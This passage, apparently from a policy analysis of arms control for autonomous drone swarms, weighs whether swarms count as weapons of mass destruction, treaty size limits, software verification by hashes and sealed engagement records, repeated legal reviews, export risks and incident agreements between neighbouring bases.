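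These statements are politically useful because neither government can now easily defend a weapon with no human role. But they offer little guidance on protective swarms, since "involved" could describe both an operator who approves every collision and a commander who activates the interceptors hours before they act. Until the two governments explain which they mean, the promise rules out hardly anything that either is known to be building.

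### Proposals aimed at swarms

Most proposals treat a swarm as one more kind of autonomous weapon. In a 2020 paper for the Air University, Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they could kill on a very large scale and could not reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. Kallenborn compares them to chemical and biological weapons, which also harm people without anyone choosing each victim.

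The number of pilots limits the size of an ordinary drone attack, because 1,000 piloted drones need about 1,000 pilots. A swarm removes that limit, so a small group could in principle direct a massacre. Kallenborn concluded in a 2020 Foreign Policy article that governments should focus on banning the riskiest autonomous weapons, including swarms, because a complete ban was unlikely.

Whether Kallenborn is right that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction depends partly on which definition a government adopts. In 1948 a UN commission defined the term as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, together with future weapons of comparable destructive effect. If each drone in a swarm of 1,000 killed one person, the attack would be an atrocity, but it would kill far fewer people than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. American criminal law uses the term for any bomb or grenade, which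 would include a single explosive drone.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military autonomy, argued in 2017 that defences against small drones were feasible and that *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film about swarms of tiny killer drones, had left them out. Jamming, nets and walls stop many drones, whereas a city has no comparable protection against a nuclear explosion. His argument is weaker for people caught outdoors without warning, and defending a whole population would cost far more than defending an air base.

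The mass-destruction argument does not apply to the interceptor swarm at the base, which is not designed to hunt people. It could apply to the fourth case if a state used the same kind of armed drones in very large numbers. A treaty could set a size limit, such as a maximum number of armed drones that may act as one swarm. The limit would cause difficulty for defenders, who need more interceptors as attacks grow, and an attacker could evade it by splitting one swarm of 500 into ten groups of 50. Combining the limit with a ban on targeting people would avoid most of the difficulty for defenders, since the limit would not need to cover interceptors.

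### Checking software that can change overnight

All of these rules are hard to verify, because a protective swarm and a prohibited one may differ only in a file that lists permitted targets. An operator could load a list containing only drones before an inspection and add people the next day. The definition in paragraph 25 worsens this problem, because a software update can give a drone a capability it lacked when it left the factory.

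Reading the code would not fully solve the problem. A state would be reluctant to show a rival how its interceptors recognise targets, since the rival could then learn to evade them. Türkiye stated that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Even with full access, inspectors could not tell from reading a neural network's code what it would do in every situation. They would have to test it, and the army could change it afterwards.

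Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint, or hash, to check whether a drone carries an approved version of its software. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. Inspectors would record the hash of the approved version and later compare it with the hash of the version on the drone. This would reveal an altered file on the drones they examined, provided the hardware reported the hash correctly, but not a second version stored elsewhere.

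In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic campaign group, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to investigate attacks after they happen. Armed forces would keep sealed records of each engagement, including evidence that a person had authorised it, and would deposit digital fingerprints of those records with an outside body. If someone alleged a violation, investigators could request the original records and use the fingerprints to check whether anyone had altered them. The scheme protects military secrets until an investigation, but it depends on states recording their attacks honestly.

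Such records would be easier to require if the expert group had kept its reference to traceability. The draft bill in the US Senate would make weapons record how they selected targets, so at least some legislators in a leading military power accept the idea. A national log might later be used for international checks, although the bill would give foreigners no access to it.

Governments could also rely on repeated legal reviews. The group's December 2025 draft called for a new review after modifications that affect a weapon's targeting functions. These might include retraining an interceptor's classifier on new drone pictures as well as adding to its target list, because retraining can change what the interceptor attacks even if the list stays the same. In September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout the draft to remove ambiguity. Engineers would still have to decide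 which changes are material, and other countries could seldom check their decision.

Exports are another gap in the proposed rules. Armenia told the September session that it would have welcomed wording on the transfer of autonomous military technology and the risk that such weapons reach unintended recipients. A supplier can deliver interceptors set to attack only drones, but the buyer may be able to change that setting. Contracts can forbid the change and suppliers can lock the software, but a determined army that has the drones has plenty of time to look for a way around the lock.

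Physical limits are easier to inspect than software limits. An interceptor with no explosives, a five-minute battery and a seeker that cannot detect ground targets is a poor weapon against people whatever software it runs. It could still ram someone, and its owners can replace its parts, but rebuilding hundreds of drones takes longer and leaves more evidence than updating their software. These limits also make the drone less flexible for the defender, who could not also use it to chase a truck.

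Neighbours can reduce some of the danger without verifying the software. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that the US and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions at sea. For the two air bases 15 kilometres apart, such an agreement might include advance notice of swarm exercises, a strip along the border that interceptors do not enter, and a telephone line between the control rooms. Each side could use radar to check whether the other's drones stayed out of the strip.
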